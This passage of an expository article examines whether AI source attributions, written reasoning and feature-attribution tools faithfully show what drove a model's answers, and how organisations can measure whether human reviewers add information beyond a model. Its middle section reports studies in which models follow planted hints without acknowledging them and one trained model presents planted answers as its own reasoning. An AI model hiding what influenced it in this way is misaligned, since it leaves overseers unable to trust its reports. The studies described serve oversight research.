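| Both | 94% | 16 to 1 |

The article multiplies the odds by 36 and the blog multiplies them by 4. Taking logarithms gives scores of 3.6 for the article, 1.4 for the blog and 0 for the timetable. The article would get a high score even if the figure in it were 14,000 and the model had misread it. This helps an overseer, because a search for pages that support the answer would miss the page that caused the error.

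The method can mislead overseers when the model has already learned the fact. Suppose it learned the article's contents in training and gives 40,000 with a probability of 90% without any sources and 95% with the article. The article only about doubles the odds of that answer, so its score falls from 3.6 to 0.7, although the answer still comes from the same reporter. An overseer who sees the low score might conclude that the model had other evidence.

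Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three similar methods and found that a passage's scores changed depending on whether the model had also been trained on its contents. They warn that software might discard a low-scoring passage that a reader needs to verify the answer. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, ContextCite did no better than chance at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims based on the model's memory.

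Copies cause a similar problem, which *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes for long documents that state a fact more than once. If the blog reprints the article, either one alone might give a probability of 80%, and both together 82%. Removing just one would lower the probability by only two points, so neither would seem to matter. ContextCite does better because its random removals sometimes take out both, and it would give each a score of about 1.9.

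### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or hidden data containing an answer key. If a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

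Such figures depend a lot on the kind of hint and on who judges the reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints.

Those models are now old. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports on eleven newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It tests an argument by Scott Emmons and colleagues, based on experiments with Google's Gemini models. The argument is that a model can act on a simple hint without mentioning it, but if the hint requires a calculation too long to do silently, the model has to write down the steps, where a reader can see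 them.

For each model, Dhoot and colleagues chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question, and the complex hint gave a calculation that led to one. They counted how often the model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint.

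With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but almost always showed that it was doing so. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it hid its use of them.

This result is less reassuring for an overseer than for someone watching for elaborate misbehaviour, because the kind of reliance an overseer most needs to hear about may be the easiest for a model to leave out. Reading 40,000 off a web page takes no calculation, so it resembles the simple hint. If the model had instead added up hourly counts from the operator's table, its reasoning would probably show the sum.

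Training can also change how a model accounts for following a hint. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After an early stage, the model often found the right answer, noticed that the planted one was different, and openly switched to it. After the next stage, which trained it on preferred responses, it followed fewer hints but more often constructed an argument for the planted answer and presented it as its own.

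OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now give users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. If a source is missing from the summary, an overseer can't tell whether it was also missing from the full reasoning.

### Heatmaps, importance scores and internal tools

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. If a model puts a patient's risk at 30% when the average is 10%, the method might assign 12 of the extra 20 points to low oxygen, 5 to a fast pulse and 3 to age. A heatmap does the same for regions of an image. The shares depend on what the method compares the patient with and how it splits effects that two inputs produce together.

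According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful explanation marks every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. A doctor can't tell whether an explanation map does this just by looking at it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can cover the right object even though the model relied on something in the background that tends to appear with it. A map that looks misplaced can also be faithful, if the model did rely on the background.

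Researchers therefore test these methods by removing inputs, as ContextCite does with text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests. One removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the prediction falls, and the other keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the prediction remains. In an earlier benchmark that retrained image models after removing the parts ranked as important, several methods were hardly better than a random ranking. A weakness of removal tests is that an image with parts missing is unlike anything the model learned from. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, a large positive score doesn't establish that an input mattered.

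Similar doubts apply to scores for patterns inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, with the effects of changing those patterns directly. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was only about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect, and they were almost no help in reliably predicting its direction.

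Karvonen and colleagues tested whether newer tools for reading a model's internal activity can identify what drove its behaviour. They established the causes by editing prompts and rerunning the model. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks random numbers between limits. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the program's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the error.

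They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, with or without one of three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. When Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's descriptions, they found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the relevant cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden quirk into the model. Ordinary behaviour may be harder for them because its cause is already visible in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect.

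Results are more encouraging on the narrower question of whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers can tell which from a model's internal state, even on types of questions they were not trained on. More complex classifiers learned shortcuts and did worse when the researchers planted the answer's wording as a decoy.

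### Using an account that is sometimes wrong

An imperfect account can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own decisions, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first models would do in similar cases. The explanations made these predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

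An overseer can allow for errors in a model's account if she knows how common they are. Suppose that, according to a list, she already has both of the AI's tram counts. If she believes the list and ignores the AI, her expected squared error is 0.200 whether or not the list is right. If she treats the counts as new, her error is 0.224 when the list is right and 0.143 when it is wrong. Given only these two choices, she should believe the list as long as it is wrong less than about 30% of the time.

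The costs of the two mistakes matter as well. Abbas and colleagues consider software that flags citations the model may not have used. If missing such a citation is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when the share of flags that are right exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best detector never got above 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, a quarter is enough. Even then, flagging reduced the weighted total of misses and false alarms by 32% for one model and by less than 8% for each of the other five.

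An overseer also needs an error rate that fits the case at hand. About 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory when the model could answer without the passages, but only 3% did when it couldn't. An overseer who applied one average rate would trust the citations too much for familiar facts and too little for obscure ones. For written reasoning, a rate measured on one model can't be applied to another, since the excess was 38 points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for the most open models.

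Companies can measure the rate for their own model by changing the evidence in a sample of their cases and running the model again. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars. This method reveals only the influences somebody thinks to change, and it can't remove what the model learned from an article in training.

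## How can one measure whether a reviewer added information?

Even when a model's list of sources is accurate, an organisation still has to find out whether the reviewers who see it add any information. It will usually know how often they agree with the model and how often they are right, but a reviewer who copies a good model will score well on both measures without adding anything. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises a similar use of agreement rates, in which developers report how closely a model's ratings match people's and treat a close match as a reason to replace the people.

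A reviewer with low accuracy may still add information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two variables, only one of which is in the algorithm's data. An expert sees both but considers only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, yet the expert's predictions contain information that no algorithm could get from that data.

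### Swapping judgments between similar cases

Alur and colleagues devised a test that can detect such information:

1. Find pairs of cases for which the algorithm has the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. Count the expert's errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two judgments. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones.

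One can test whether an expert added information by swapping her judgments between two cases with identical algorithm inputs. If she knows nothing beyond those inputs, it doesn't matter which case gets which judgment. If swapping usually makes the judgments worse, she must have been able to tell such cases apart using information that wasn't in the inputs.

Suppose a model and two raters judge 12 claims in six pairs. The model has equivalent evidence for both claims in a pair and gives them the same verdict. One rater copies the model, and the other does her own research.

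| Pair | Truth | Model and copying rater | Independent rater | Her errors | Her errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, false | true, true | true, false | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | true, false | true, true | true, false | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | false, true | true, true | false, true | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | true, true | true, true | false, false | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | false, false | false, false | true, false | 1 | 1 |
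| 6 | false, false | false, false | false, true | 1 | 1 |

The copying rater is more accurate, with nine claims right to the independent rater's eight. But swapping the copying rater's two ratings within a pair changes nothing, because they are the same. Swapping the independent rater's ratings adds errors in the first three pairs and removes none in any pair.

Three pairs are too few to rule out luck. If she had been guessing, she would have had a one in eight chance of getting all three the right way round. With seven pairs, the chance of getting them all the right way round would be one in 128.

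Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days.

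By this standard, physicians were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the physicians were being cautious. They admitted 86% of patients and sent home only about 1% of those who had a bad outcome, whereas the rule would have sent home 27% of them.

The test showed that the physicians also knew something the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. Swapping them would have made no difference in the rest, mostly because the physicians had admitted both patients or because both patients had the same outcome. The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score.

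A hospital can't learn from this how much the physicians' knowledge is worth, or whether a model that reads the whole medical record would lack it. The test can also mislead if the expert's decision affects the outcome, for instance if admitted patients get more procedures simply because they are in hospital. At these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on urgent treatment after the emergency physician had admitted the patient, which reduces the problem.

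When a model reads documents, two cases hardly ever have the same inputs. An organisation can instead pair cases for which the model gave the same output, but a positive result then shows only that the rater added to the model's verdict, which she can do without information beyond the model's inputs. For example, a rater who notices a mistake by rereading the model's own source would pass. She would not pass if the pairs matched on inputs, since a better model could have found the mistake in the same source.

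### Cases that algorithms can't tell apart

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah replace identical pairs with larger groups. They choose a set of algorithms and group the cases so that, within each group, the predictions of every algorithm in the set are at most weakly related to the outcome. They then fit a separate formula in each group to predict the outcome from the expert's judgment. If her judgment is uninformative in a group, that group's formula gives it no weight.

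Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and no algorithm can tell which half. The best algorithm can only give every patient a 50% probability of disease, for an expected squared error of 0.25. If a doctor correctly identifies 70% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, the probability of disease is 70% when she says "sick" and 30% when she says "healthy". Using these probabilities lowers the expected squared error to 0.21.

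Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in one group of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified every patient as having the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have it, and missed 7% to 27% of those who did. All three had a better overall score in this group than any of the algorithms.

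If a hospital had sent radiologists only the X-rays on which its algorithms disagreed, the radiologists would not have seen these patients' X-rays. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have read the same image differently. They might have added more if they had also had the patient's history. However, five other radiologists set the correct answers by majority vote, so part of the advantage may reflect habits that radiologists share.

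### Putting a number on the contribution

Guo and colleagues developed a measure of how much a signal contributes, called the marginal value of a signal. Applying it to a reviewer requires fitting two statistical predictors to past cases, one that predicts the outcome from the model's output alone and one that also uses the reviewer's judgment. The predictors are then used to choose the decision with the best expected score in each new case. The value of the reviewer's judgment is the second predictor's average score minus the first's.

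In the example with 12 claims, the best policy without a rater is to follow the model, which gets nine right. With the independent rater's judgments as well, the best policy is to call a claim true only if she and the model both do, which gets ten right. She adds one correct answer even though she is less accurate than the model, and the copying rater adds none. (A real calculation would test the policy on claims that had played no part in choosing it.)

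Guo and colleagues used the measure to re-analyse an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Participants gave a first answer, saw a computer vision model's prediction, and could then revise their answer. The researchers first calculated the value an ideal decision-maker could attain using the answers, the predictions and seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as a flickering face. The ideal decision-maker could attain about 65% of that value from the AI's predictions alone, about 15% from people's first answers alone, and about 30% from their revised answers alone.

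Participants discarded more than half of what the AI offered, since their revised answers would have held the full 65% if they had copied it. The figures don't show how much people could have added to the AI, because their 15% may repeat part of its 65%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), which contains an earlier version of the analysis, explains that measuring this requires calculating how much people's answers would add for someone who already has the AI's predictions.

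The measure can also identify which evidence people and the AI each neglect. The AI used flickering faces well, but people used them poorly. Seeing the AI's predictions helped people only somewhat, perhaps because they couldn't tell from a prediction that they should look for flicker.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether an explanation could direct people to such evidence. They had 421 participants estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The model used six facts about each house. Participants saw two of these only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so they could hardly use them themselves. Some participants saw ordinary SHAP scores, which show how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted price. Others also saw highlights on the facts that accounted for most of what the prediction added to people's existing knowledge.

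Compared with their unaided estimates, participants' average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with SHAP scores alone, and 6.0 with the prediction and no explanation. With a second model, which was equally accurate but used only the four facts people understood, error fell by 5.3 points with highlights. The overall results for that model imply a drop of about 6.3 points without them. Highlighting what the AI adds seems to help only when it adds something substantial.

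A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people used the information in an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, re-analysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7.

### Training a model to find what a recommendation missed

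The highlights in the house-price experiment showed what the model could add to people's judgment. An overseer who wants to correct a model instead needs evidence that isn't already reflected in the model's recommendation. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, *ComplLLM*, to point out such evidence. It reads a text, such as a radiologist's report, together with a recommendation from another source, and lists findings in the text that should change the decision.

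The researchers built ComplLLM from the small model Qwen3-8B. To train it, they first had a language model list the findings that appear across many texts. They then estimated how much each finding would improve the best decision of someone who already had the recommendation. ComplLLM learned to name the smallest set of findings that brought the largest improvement, and it received no reward for findings that weren't in the text.

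They tried it on three tasks:

- In **medical diagnosis**, ComplLLM looked in radiology reports for signs of heart trouble that an image model's prediction had not captured. Two physicians reviewed six cases between them and found most of the findings sensible, but in one case ComplLLM had missed the patient's history of heart problems.
- In **content moderation**, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation, which was the label that one demographic group of annotators had given. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only this label and 60.9% with ComplLLM's findings as well.
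- In **paper reviewing**, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. It was right 76.6% of the time when it had the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had the points ComplLLM had picked out of those reviews.

Each participant in the moderation task judged some conversations with each kind of help. One kind was a prediction from another model that the researchers had trained on the same data. These predictions contained more useful information than ComplLLM's findings, but participants were right only 48.2% of the time when given these predictions. Like DeepMind's new raters, they did better with specific evidence than with another verdict.

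In two of the tasks, though, the "correct" answer was an opinion. The moderation answers came from a majority of annotators, and the paper decisions came from conference chairs who had presumably read the same reviews. A point in a review can help predict a chair's decision because it persuaded the chair, whether or not it was right about the paper.

### New information that changes nothing

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests like those of Alur and colleagues measure the wrong thing. A reviewer may know something the model doesn't, but that knowledge doesn't improve the decision if it never changes which action is best.

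Suppose a model estimates a 40% probability of disease, and a radiologist correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. The probability rises to 73% if she says the disease is present and falls to 14% if she says it is absent.

If a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, a hospital should treat patients whose chance of disease is above 50%. Without the radiologist, it would treat nobody with this prediction and be right 60% of the time. Asking her would raise that to 80%. But if the treatment is a dangerous operation, and operating needlessly is five times as bad as missing a case, the hospital should operate only above 83%. It wouldn't operate at 14%, 40% or 73%, so it gains nothing by asking her.

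Shah and colleagues checked how often this happens, using five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist and an image model disagreed most. The radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 11% of these cases when the treatment threshold was 50%, and in 97% when it was 83%.

This matters to a hospital that can have radiologists review only some X-rays. At the 50% threshold, reviewing the 20% of cases where a reading was most likely to improve the decision produced about 16 more correct decisions per 100 cases. Choosing the cases where a reading would most improve the predicted probability produced nine more, and choosing at random produced eight more. At the 83% threshold, no way of choosing cases helped much.

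The objection applies to Guo and colleagues' measure only when the score depends on something other than the decision. In the deepfake study they scored probabilities, so any improvement in a probability counted. If they had instead scored decisions by the harm of removing a genuine video or leaving up a fake one, information that changed no decision would have had no value.

Information that doesn't change a decision on its own may still change it when combined with other information. If a second radiologist, equally accurate and with independent errors, also says the disease is present, the probability rises from 73% to 91%, which is high enough that the hospital should operate. If the hospital tested each radiologist separately, it would miss this effect and conclude that neither was worth asking.

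### What an organisation has to record

To run these tests, an organisation needs the reviewer's judgment from before she saw the model's output, because her later judgment may already contain the model's. That first judgment shows what she could have added to the model. The organisation can then compare it with her final judgment, which shows what she did add, to find out whether seeing the output led her to drop something valuable.

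The organisation also needs a record, for each case, of the model's inputs and output and of what the reviewer saw. To test a disclosure, it could show the model's sources to a random half of its reviewers and calculate how much information each half's final judgments add to the model's output. If disclosure directs reviewers to evidence the model lacked, the half who saw the sources should add more. If it only persuades them to agree with the model, that half may be more accurate but will add no more than the other half.

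Finally, the measurement requires outcomes or trusted labels that don't derive from either judgment. In another analysis, Guo and colleagues compared image models with radiologists' reports on whether patients had heart trouble. They took the correct answers from blood tests, so neither the models nor the reports could score better by sharing the habits of a panel of radiologists. The image models and the reports each contained information that the other lacked.

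Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions are unsuitable for this measurement because they raise that model's score. Schroeder and colleagues found this effect for both Llama and GPT-4. Using another language model as the judge creates a similar problem, because the judge may share the biases of the model it is grading (Dietz, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*).

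### Ratings used for training and evaluation

If comments are used to improve a model's answers, one can measure what a comment added by having the model revise the answer with and without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this test with simulated user comments on 2,000 answers in which they had planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without a comment and 96% with one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. The same comment therefore adds less when the model would have found the error anyway.

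With 1,000 comments from real users, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because nobody had planted the errors, so a judge model had to decide whether each revision did what the user had asked. Its decisions matched those of human annotators only weakly.

The experiment also shows why a model's judgment can't simply replace ground truth. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with a comment. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions made with and without the comment. It chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. A company that relied on this judge would have undervalued the comments that gave the model new information.

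Often there is no known error for a reviewer to fix. When people rate which of two chatbot answers is better, their preferences may be the only truth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect raters who copy a language model in such tasks. Among questions to which the model gives the same answer, a rater gains points for agreeing with another rater on the same question and loses points when her answer to one question matches the other rater's answer to a different question.

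Suppose the model labels every comment in a set "toxic". Two raters who copy it agree on every comment, but their answers also always match across different comments, so they score 100% − 100%, or zero. Two raters who judge the comments themselves might each call 60% of them toxic and agree on 80%. Their answers to different comments would match 52% of the time by chance, so they would score 80% − 52%, or 28 points.

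In a test on preference ratings, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. The method scored a genuine rater above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a score based only on agreement with other raters. The method works best when the organisation checks against the same model the cheaters used. It is less reliable against someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer.

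For factual claims, scoring raters against one another can reward raters who are wrong, because it favours information that several of them share, and private information may belong to only one. If the model never found the newspaper article about the tram but two raters did, they would earn points for agreeing on 40,000 passengers even if the reporter had misheard the figure. A third rater who had seen the operator's own table would lose points for disagreeing with them.

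An organisation can get around this by paying for a thorough check of a random sample of items, such as asking the tram operator for its passenger counts, and running the tests on that sample. Kim proposes a related way to save money, in which a language model rates every item and people rate only some, with more human ratings where the model predicts them poorly. But some judgments, such as whether a business proposal has depth, can't be checked against an outside source. When one reviewer disagrees with both the model and her colleagues about a proposal's depth, none of these tests can show whether she has noticed something they missed or is wrong.
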